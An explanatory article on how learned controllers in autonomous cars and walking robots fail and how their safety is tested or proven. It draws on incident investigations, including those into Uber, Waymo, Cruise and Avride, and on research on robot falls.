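# Safety of learned controllers in autonomous driving and legged robots: falls, collisions and the gap between testing and proof

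## What a learned controller is and what it would mean for it to be safe

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that turns sensor readings, or estimates of a machine's state, into commands for the machine. Engineers choose the network's shape, the data or simulator it trains on and a score to improve. A training program then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, until the score is high. Older controllers follow rules or equations that a person wrote and can read. Learned controllers now steer robotaxis and private cars and move the legs of four-legged and humanoid robots.

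An error by a learned controller can make a car hit someone or a robot fall over. Developers mainly offer experience as evidence of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged more than 200 million driverless miles when it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Experience may not be enough, because deep networks are hard to interpret, often do poorly in situations unlike their training data, and can fail when their input is changed in small, deliberately crafted ways (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). Whether anyone can offer more than a good record depends on what "safe" means, and a precise definition has to cover the network and the machine as one system.

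### The closed loop

A controller works in a cycle. A car takes measurements with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), and a walking robot with gyroscopes and joint encoders. Software usually combines these measurements into a state estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead or the tilt of the robot's trunk, and the network uses it to compute a command. Some networks use the raw measurements instead. Motors, brakes or steering then carry out the command, which affects what the sensors measure next.

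Three short equations describe one turn of the cycle. Write x(t) for the state of the machine and its surroundings at step t, o(t) for what the sensors report, u(t) for the command, π for the network and d(t) for disturbances such as a gust, a slippery patch or another driver's braking. Then:

o(t) = h(x(t), d(t))
u(t) = π(o(t))
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here h stands for the sensors and f for the physics. Engineers call the whole arrangement the closed loop, because each command changes the state from which the next command follows. (Many networks also keep a memory of earlier inputs, which then counts as part of the state.)

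The loop matters for safety because errors can build on one another. A car that steers slightly wide gets an unusual camera image, to which the network may respond worse, so the car may drift further. Replaying recorded sensor data can't reveal this, because the recording stays the same whatever the network commands. Waymo compares such open-loop replay to stepping into a video where the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Its engineers rely on closed-loop simulation, where the other vehicles do react.

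### What a walking network receives and produces

Neural networks that control walking are small enough to write out in full. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One is "blind", meaning it has no measurements of the ground ahead. The other receives terrain heights, and a team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same details for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs 100 kg.

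| How many numbers the network receives | ANYmal, blind | ANYmal, with terrain | TOCABI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded walking and turning speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Direction of gravity relative to the body (its tilt) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Velocity of the body | 6 | 6 | 3 (rotation only) |
| Joint angles | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Joint speeds | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Previous command to the joints | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Timing of the gait | none | 13 | 2 |
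| Recent history of the joints | none | 72 | none |
| Terrain heights around the robot | none | 208 | none |
| Total | 48 | 341 | 47 |

The blind ANYmal network and the main TOCABI network each produce 12 joint targets, one desired angle per joint. The ANYmal network with terrain heights produces settings for a rhythmic gait, which further software converts into joint commands. A joint target is still not a force. A simple rule called a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns it into a motor torque:

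τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

where q is the joint's present angle, q̇ its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The joint behaves as though a spring pulled it toward the target and a damper slowed it down. TOCABI's network issues new targets 125 times a second. Any claim about whether the robot will fall therefore concerns the network, the PD rule, the motors and the floor, since all of them shape the next state.

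A network that drives from camera images is far larger. In his February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, roughly estimated that 30 seconds of history from eight five-megapixel cameras amounts to about two billion tokens (units of input). From these the network must produce two numbers, the next steering angle and the next acceleration. Elluswamy said the difficulty is finding the real reason for the right action in all that input, because a network can just as easily pick up a coincidence.

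### Two ways to train

In imitation learning, the network copies recorded behaviour. Engineers feed it sensor data from a real drive, compare its output with what the driver did next, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference. With enough driving data, the network learns to respond much as the drivers did, without anyone having to define good driving. Elluswamy said Tesla's fleet could produce 500 years of driving data per day, most of it dull, so the company selects the unusual moments. The weakness of imitation is that, in a closed loop, the network's own mistakes may lead it into situations that recordings of competent drivers hardly cover.

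Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example to copy. The network acts, a formula awards points for the result at each step, and the training program raises the total. In the notation that Shi and colleagues use, training looks for the weights

θ* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a factor just below one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many runs. For TOCABI the reward has terms for following the commanded speed, for a natural gait, and against wasted energy, hard impacts and jerky motion.

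Learning by trial and error takes a vast number of trials, and many early ones end in a fall, so researchers run them in simulation. But the simulator's physics differs from the real robot's, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary quantities such as sensor noise, time delays, the robot's dynamics and the pushes it receives from one simulated run to the next. They hope that a network able to cope with all the variants will also cope with the real robot.

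Randomizing a simulator's parameters has a limit, which Cha and colleagues derive from the equations of motion. It has the same effect as adding an extra torque at each joint, and the simulator's formulas determine which extra torques can occur. If those formulas leave out some form of friction in the gears, no choice of random values will reproduce it.

Many systems combine the two methods. Waymo drew heavily on human driving data in its early years and now also trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

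### Separate parts or one trained whole

For most of their history, self-driving cars ran on a modular pipeline. A perception module identified the objects in the scene, a prediction module estimated where they would go, a planning module chose a path and a control module followed it. The design's main advantage is that engineers can test each module alone. Its problems arise between modules. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a perception module tuned to detect as many objects as possible may do little to improve the plan. Any information it leaves out is also unavailable to the later modules.

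An end-to-end system optimizes the whole chain for the final driving behaviour. In its purest form, one network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy defended this with the example of a large puddle that the car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car's cameras have a clear view. A list of separate rules, such as avoiding puddles and staying out of the oncoming lane, handles such trade-offs badly.

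The opposing argument is that pure end-to-end systems are hard to inspect and validate because they have no component boundaries at which to test. Pratik Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, makes this argument in *Compound AI* (2026), while accepting that such systems generalize well. GM has an interest in the comparison because it is promoting a design between end-to-end and modular, but the point about boundaries is valid regardless.

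The term "end-to-end" has also become ambiguous. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who treats it as a way of training. In this sense, a system can have distinct modules and still be end-to-end, as long as the error signal at the output adjusts all of them.

Most public information about which companies use which design comes from the companies themselves. Tesla describes its system as a single network that turns sensor input into driving actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla dropped hand-written driving code for city streets during 2024 and for highways at the end of September that year. The British company Wayve presents its system as one large network, although Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram. The Chinese company XPeng says its second-generation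 model generates driving commands directly from visual signals, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026). Volkswagen is that model's first outside customer, according to CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen becomes XPENG's first customer for VLA 2.0 intelligent driving system* (2026).

Other companies keep more structure. Waymo trains its components together but has them produce explicit objects and road maps as intermediate outputs, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo says that this layer is also partly AI. The driver-assistance system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety system, according to its supplier NVIDIA. In Aurora's self-driving trucks, one part of the system proposes many possible manoeuvres and another ranks them, as the company's *AI alignment* explains. The result must also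 follow fixed rules of the road. By 2026, the practical disagreement is mostly about how much checkable structure to keep inside and around a learned system.

### Safety as a mathematical statement

A safety property is a statement that a machine never reaches a bad state, given where it starts and what may disturb it. In symbols:

for every x(0) ∈ I, every d ∈ D and every t ≥ 0: x(t) ∉ A

I is the set of allowed starting states, D the set of allowed disturbances over time, and A the set of unsafe states.

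For a car following another on a straight road, the set I might contain every situation in which both travel at 25 metres per second or less, the follower is no faster than the leader, and the gap is at least 50 metres. D might include braking by the leader at up to 8 metres per second squared at any moment, and A would contain every state in which the gap is zero. For a walking robot, the set I might contain all standing poses with the trunk within five degrees of upright, and D all sideways and forward pushes of up to 100 newtons, the limit that Shi and colleagues set in one of their experiments. A would contain every state in which the trunk touches the ground.

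Whether a controller can satisfy the property, and how much that would show, depends on the choice of sets. No controller can satisfy it if D lets a pedestrian step out one metre ahead of a fast car. If D contains only dry roads and polite drivers, satisfying it is little evidence that the car is safe on real roads. The formula is also a stricter standard than most people apply to human drivers, because a single bad case among billions makes it false.

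Some requirements involve deadlines, and for these engineers use signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Its building blocks are comparisons of a measured quantity with a threshold. Two operators do most of the work: □ over an interval means "at every moment in it", and ◇ means "at some moment in it". A rule for recovering from a stumble could read:

□[0,60] ( tilt ≥ 15° ⇒ ◇[0,1] tilt ≤ 5° )

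If the trunk leans by 15 degrees or more at any time in the first minute, it must be back within 5 degrees no more than a second later. The logic also gives each run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfied or broke the rule. If the rule is that a gap must stay above 5 metres, a run whose smallest gap was 7 metres has robustness +2, and one whose gap shrank to 4 metres has −1.

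Training does not ensure a property of this kind, because it maximizes average reward, while the property must hold in every case. Suppose one walking policy never falls and scores 990 points per run. A second scores 1,000 points, except in one run in 10,000, when it falls and scores nothing. Its average is 999.9, so training that maximizes average reward would select the policy that falls. Even with a penalty of 50,000 points per fall, the second policy would still average 994.9. A large enough penalty would reverse the order, but only if falls occur during training. Rewards also mix safety with other aims. Shi and colleagues observe that performance terms such as speed tracking often dominate the total, so even deliberately lowering the reward need not cause a fall. Imitation has a similar problem, since a policy can differ little from human drivers on average and still differ greatly at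 the worst moment.

### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing runs the real machine or a simulation through a number of cases and records how often it fails. Falsification tries to disprove a safety property through a directed search for one case that violates it, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the property holds. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies the property in every case the model allows.

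Companies use these words more freely. Waymo defines demonstrably safe AI as AI "where safety is proven, not just promised", and backs this with crash rates and simulation, which are forms of testing. In a second talk under the same title, in June 2026, Elluswamy said that one can "make guarantees" about rare situations by checking a network's intermediate outputs, such as whether it had detected that a road was closed. Such checks can show why a car acted as it did on a given drive, but they don't cover drives that nobody has examined, where a safety property must also hold.

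## How learned driving systems collide

A self-driving car's collision can begin in perception, prediction or planning. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so even a flawless planner can steer the car into a pedestrian whom the perception software has lost. If a stage fails, the car needs a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a remote human for advice.

Investigators can often identify the stage of the driving system where a crash began. They have more difficulty establishing whether a trained network caused the failure, because any stage may combine networks with hand-written rules, and companies rarely publish which part does what.

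Some collisions may involve no fault in the chain. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. If a child appears close enough to a moving car, braking cannot prevent the impact. Investigators can still ask whether the car should have been going slower outside a school, which is a question about planning.

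### Perception: a death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, published a report that remains one of the most detailed public accounts of how a self-driving car came to hit someone.

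The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in under three seconds, so there was time to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

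The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a further rule that delayed any braking for one second, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. After the delay the car was too close to stop, and the engineers had designed it to give a warning and slow gradually in that situation instead of braking fully. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The test driver, whose job was to step in, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

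Object classifiers of this kind are usually trained networks, so the unstable labels may well have been a learned fault. Engineers chose to discard the positions and to include the one-second delay.

### Prediction: Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, extended. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (A recall of this sort is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars and simply installs new software.)

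Waymo's cars have features that move them out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, so the car moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its stop arm out. In the first case Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went on.

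According to Waymo, the yielding features had existed for some time without producing this behaviour. The new prediction method may even have been better on most roads. The fault came from combining the two, so engineers who tested either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo did not report whether either part is learned. The prediction method probably is, at least in part, since Waymo trains its driving components together.

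### Planning: Avride's lane changes

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE26003) into Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes, many of them in Dallas and some in Austin. One person had a minor injury. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, lists three patterns from the agency's account: cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA said the driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that incidents had steadily become less frequent relative to its mileage.

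In August Avride filed recall 26E-059, which covers 223 vehicles. Cars running software older than version RC-01-05 could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, and Avride was to update every affected car by 31 August. That description fits a planning fault, in which the car accepts unsafe gaps, but it fits the other two patterns less well. A car that hits a stationary object may have planned badly, or its perception software may have missed the object. The recall summary contains no information on whether the faulty component was a trained network.

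All 16 cars also had a human fallback, a safety monitor in the driver's seat who was ready to take over, but the monitors did not prevent the crashes. When a car veers at the last moment, the monitor may have a second or less to notice and react.

### Fallback: a wrong response after the first mistake

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started again and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. If it had stayed stopped, the case would have been mainly about the human driver.

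The car pulled over because its collision detection software classified the impact as a hit from the side, according to Cruise's recall filing and a report the company commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The system was designed to clear the lane after that type of collision, which is sensible after a minor scrape but dangerous when a person is under the car. Exponent also found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not correctly classify or track her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the response so that cars would stay put after such a crash. The published explanation places the fault in the collision detection subsystem but does not establish whether that subsystem was learned.

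A human fallback can also fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of Waymo's later school bus cases, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. In daylight and clear weather, the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

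The agent made the decisive error, so the learned software was not solely at fault in this pass. But the car needed help with a large yellow bus at close range in good light, which suggests that its perception software could not classify the signals with confidence. The system also accepted the agent's wrong answer, although its own camera images could have shown the error. NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

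### Tesla, where outsiders cannot separate the links

Tesla describes its system as a single network, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a failure came from perception, prediction or planning. NHTSA's investigations therefore tend to start from what the car did.

Two investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concern the supervised system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, in which a human driver must stay ready to take over. The agency opened the first in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It mainly examined whether the system can detect when its cameras no longer have a good enough view, and respond. A year later the agency opened the second, covering about 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the oncoming lane.

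NHTSA received a petition about Tesla's robotaxis on 23 September 2026 and opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on 9 October. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis and lists no crashes. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and NHTSA has so far committed only to deciding whether to grant the petition.

When a car speeds near a school, for example, its behaviour reveals little about the cause, and each possible cause needs a different repair. The network may have failed to detect the sign or the flashing beacon. The car may have lacked information about when the lower limit applies. Or the network may have learned to speed from human drivers, many of whom do so.

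### Whether the school bus fix worked

Waymo's engineers identified the school bus fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in passes. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". The report does not describe the validation tests. With the new software, a car should no longer prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

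In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when school buses run.

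The timing of those five passes weakens them as evidence against the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 passes to between 19 August and 14 November, so all five happened during the rollout, when some cars may still have had the old software.

NHTSA was following the dispute, and on 24 November Topka, the director of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. The company considered its recent software changes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

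By then the district had a case that the rollout could not explain. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped for nearly a minute with its red lights flashing. By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

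The fix did not end the behaviour. Whether it reduced it is harder to tell, even in a city with cameras on its buses. If passes happened at random at the old rate of 1.5 a week, the chance of a week without any would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so a quiet week right after an update is weak evidence that the update worked. From mid-November to mid-January the district recorded about five more passes. Schools were open for roughly five and a half weeks of that time, so the old rate would have produced about eight. Chance alone would give five or fewer about one time in six, so the count is compatible with either a partial repair or none.

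On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the earlier remedy had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

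*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but marks the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and "received no citations since March".

Neither statement settles the matter. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If there had been 20 passes in those two months and 30 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. Without the totals, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can check whether something like this happened.

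Waymo's report of no citations since March is good news, but it is a weaker claim than having had no passes. A pass leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and a police officer reviews the case. Passes can also happen only on school days, and the months since March include the summer holiday.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and leave the fault

The school bus passes had at least three causes. According to the recall report, one was the interaction between prediction and the features for making way. In the January case, a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The federal investigation began after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*).

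Correcting the first cause does nothing about the other two. The recall's remedy changes the car's priorities so that it stays still for a bus whose signals are on, which works only if the software recognises that they are on. Suppose engineers test the correction on recordings and simulations of the passes they have already explained. In each of them the car wrongly moved off to clear the way, and with the new priorities it stays still, so the fix succeeds in every test. But the test set may not contain a bus whose lights the network fails to recognise. Waymo has not published its tests, so this is only a plausible account, but it would explain how a company could validate a fix in good faith and still see the behaviour return.

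According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise them. Waymo told The Independent that this work covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had materially improved. Because recognising light patterns is a perception task, this work also suggests a perception problem, which the recall report does not mention.

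Learned components make such repairs harder to confirm. In hand-written software, an engineer can often find the faulty rule, change it and work out which other situations depend on it. A trained network has no single line to correct. Engineers can retrain it with more stopped buses in the data or a higher penalty for passing one, but this adjusts many weights at once and may alter the car's behaviour in scenes without a bus, so they have to repeat their other tests as well. They can instead leave the network alone and add a fixed rule that holds the car while a stop arm is out. The rule is easy to check, but it relies on the same perception software to detect the arm. Engineers have to judge either repair by examples because no formal definition of correct road behaviour exists.

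Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket does not change a network's weights. The behaviour changes only when the company trains or edits the software and installs a new version, and then it changes in every car that receives it. The August release therefore introduced the fault across the fleet. The November fix was incomplete, but a complete one would have removed the fault just as widely.

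Waymo has had similar trouble with freeway construction. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). Its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them. The autumn cases may come from the fault behind the June recall or from a related one, since both would make the cars behave in much the same way.

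California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet.

Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a remedy, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps. In both cases the company narrowed the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which it declares the system fit. Anyone can verify the result, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever its network has learned, but the restriction does not repair the controller.

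### What crash and recall records leave out

Public records include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing them. The district found the passes only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review video from its stop-arm cameras, as described in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without such cameras might have found none. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

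The counts also measure different things. The Austin school district counted 19 passes in the autumn of 2025. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations that the company linked to the fault it had described, but doesn't name a city. The summary of NHTSA's 2026 query lists eight citations from the Austin district. All three numbers may be correct, since some passes may not have led to citations and some citations may have had causes other than the one Waymo identified. But using any one of them as the number of failures could be wrong by a factor of two.

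NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, so it does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The order also has a lower reporting threshold for driverless systems than for driver assistance, so a minor bump by a robotaxi can enter the record when the same bump by a supervised Tesla does not. Comparing the companies by their number of reports is therefore misleading, and differences in miles driven distort the comparison further.

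Information about causes is even scarcer. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so for the narrative part of its crash reports. In Waymo's school bus recall report, the field for the cause is blank, although the company explained the behaviour elsewhere in the document. That explanation gives no more detail than "changes to the method" of prediction. An outside engineer would need to know what changed, which tests the new version passed before its release and how often it failed afterwards.

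A company's crash report can also leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to pay penalties over its reporting and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

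## How learned walking controllers fall

The controller of a two-legged robot has to keep correcting for as long as the robot is standing, because the robot's weight sits high above two small feet and any lean tends to grow. By contrast, a car whose controller fails can usually brake, and it stays put once it has stopped.

### Balance as an inverted pendulum

Engineers often simplify a walking robot to an inverted pendulum. They treat its mass as a single point, the centre of mass, which stays at a constant height z and balances on a weightless leg. Write x for the horizontal position of that point, p for the spot where the foot presses on the floor and g for gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The body then accelerates away from the foot according to

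ẍ = (g/z)(x − p)

so the further it leans, the faster it falls. If the body is moving at speed v, there is one spot where a foot can land and bring it to rest directly overhead. Pratt and colleagues introduced this "capture point" in 2006:

ξ = x + v√(z/g)

Differentiating ξ and substituting the first equation gives dξ/dt = (ξ − p)/√(z/g). The distance between the capture point and the foot therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every √(z/g) seconds.

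For a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, that time is about 0.3 seconds. If someone pushes it to a speed of 0.5 m/s while its body is directly above its foot, the capture point moves about 0.15 m ahead of the foot, an easy step. If the robot does nothing, that distance grows to 0.41 m after 0.3 seconds and 1.1 m after 0.6 seconds, by which point it is too far for a single step. Shorter robots have less time.

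Real robots can recover in ways that the model leaves out, such as swinging their arms, bending at the waist or taking several steps. They can also stop by pressing down with their toes if the capture point still lies under the foot. Four-legged robots have a wider base and can absorb small pushes without stepping.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

The usual emergency stop cuts power to the motors. This works for an industrial arm, whose brakes hold the joints in place, and for a wheeled robot, which rolls to a halt on a stable base. A biped without power cannot press its toes down or take a step, and its hips and knees fold under its weight. Even if its legs stayed stiff, a capture point (the spot where it would have to step to come to rest) only 1 cm from where the foot presses would be 27 cm away a second later.

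A robot that goes limp also lands hard. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated falls of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree that is 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg. Accelerations and joint forces were higher with zero motor torque than under any of the active controllers. But the robot regained its balance when the team removed the torque for half a second and then restored it.

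A robot that thrashes may be more dangerous to people nearby than one that falls, and an operator sometimes has to cut the power to stop it. In a 2025 test in China, a Unitree H1 humanoid began to thrash and knocked over the computer that controlled it. According to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, the cause was badly tuned balancing software, and only a complete shutdown ended the movements.

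Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has an alternative for less urgent cases. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot is lower and has a wider base, so losing power should matter much less. But kneeling takes time and requires a working controller, which a thrashing robot lacks.

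### What makes a walking robot lose its balance

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes of falls in experiments with real hardware, then reproduced those causes in simulation to collect examples of a G1 falling.

| Cause | How the team reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Measurement errors 2 to 10 times as large as in training |
| Push | A sudden change in the trunk's speed of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
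| Slip | A sudden horizontal speed of 1 m/s for the supporting foot |
| Trip | Unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Up to 200 milliseconds between measurement and movement |
| Robot differs from its model | Joint stiffness and damping at 0.2 to 3 times the normal values, and a centre of mass 10 cm out of place |

The team chose large values to make the robot fall, so the values don't measure how common each cause of falling is. Meng and colleagues found that the causes rarely occur alone, and each simulated run combined up to three of them.

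Whether a robot survives a push depends heavily on how its controller was trained. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four controllers with the same network design on a simulated G1 robot. Each push changed the robot's speed by 3 m/s, about the same impulse as a force of 100 newtons applied for one second. This moved the capture point roughly 0.8 m, so the robot needed several steps to recover. A trial counted as a fall if the trunk touched the ground, or if the body dropped below 30 cm or tilted more than about 53 degrees. The controller trained on task rewards alone stayed up in 5.5% of trials, and the best controller stayed up in 91.4%.

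The best controller was trained with an extra reward for keeping momentum, contact forces and footfall timing close to those in a simplified physics model. When Lee and colleagues left out the information about which feet were on the ground, success fell to 30.5%. They showed the real robot recovering from pushes but did not measure its success rate.

A well-placed foot helps only if it grips. In the pendulum model, the floor pushes back along the leg, so the 0.15 m step in the earlier example needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. Dry floors have more friction than that, but ice may not. A harder push requires a longer step, which needs more friction. The network may also respond badly to a slippery floor if the simulator never included one in training.

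If the software's estimate of a robot's tilt is wrong by 3 degrees, the robot's centre of mass is almost 5 cm off to one side when the estimate shows it standing straight. A constant error like this does not average out over successive readings, as random noise partly does. Adding fresh noise to every reading in training may therefore do little to prepare a controller for a sensor that drifts.

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of delay, motor limits and simulator flaws on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained several versions of a controller, changing one component at a time. The full version had a penalty for energy use, limits on quantities such as motor torque, and a map of the terrain. It learned to trot, always with at least one foot on the ground. Without the energy penalty, the robot learned to bound and spent 22% to 26% of the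 time in the air.

In simulation, the bounding controller handled harder terrain than the trotting one. But on a real course with platforms 10 and 20 cm high and a downhill ramp, the bounding controller failed all five attempts, while the trotting controller succeeded in four of five. The team counted any manual intervention as a failure, so some failures may not have been falls. If the two controllers were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

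Timing is the likely reason. When Kordos and colleagues added a delay of 20 milliseconds (one control step) in simulation, the bounding controller's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trotting controller's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. A robot in mid-air cannot push against the floor to correct a mistake until it lands.

The bounding robot also exceeded a motor operating limit in 14% of time steps on the real course, compared with 1.2% for the trotting robot. A motor at its limit cannot deliver the movement the network commands, and heat can lower that limit during a run. Han Gang, a motion control engineer at the Beijing company X-Humanoid, said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that rapid arm swings can overheat a running robot's shoulders, and that engineers have to watch the hips in half-marathons.

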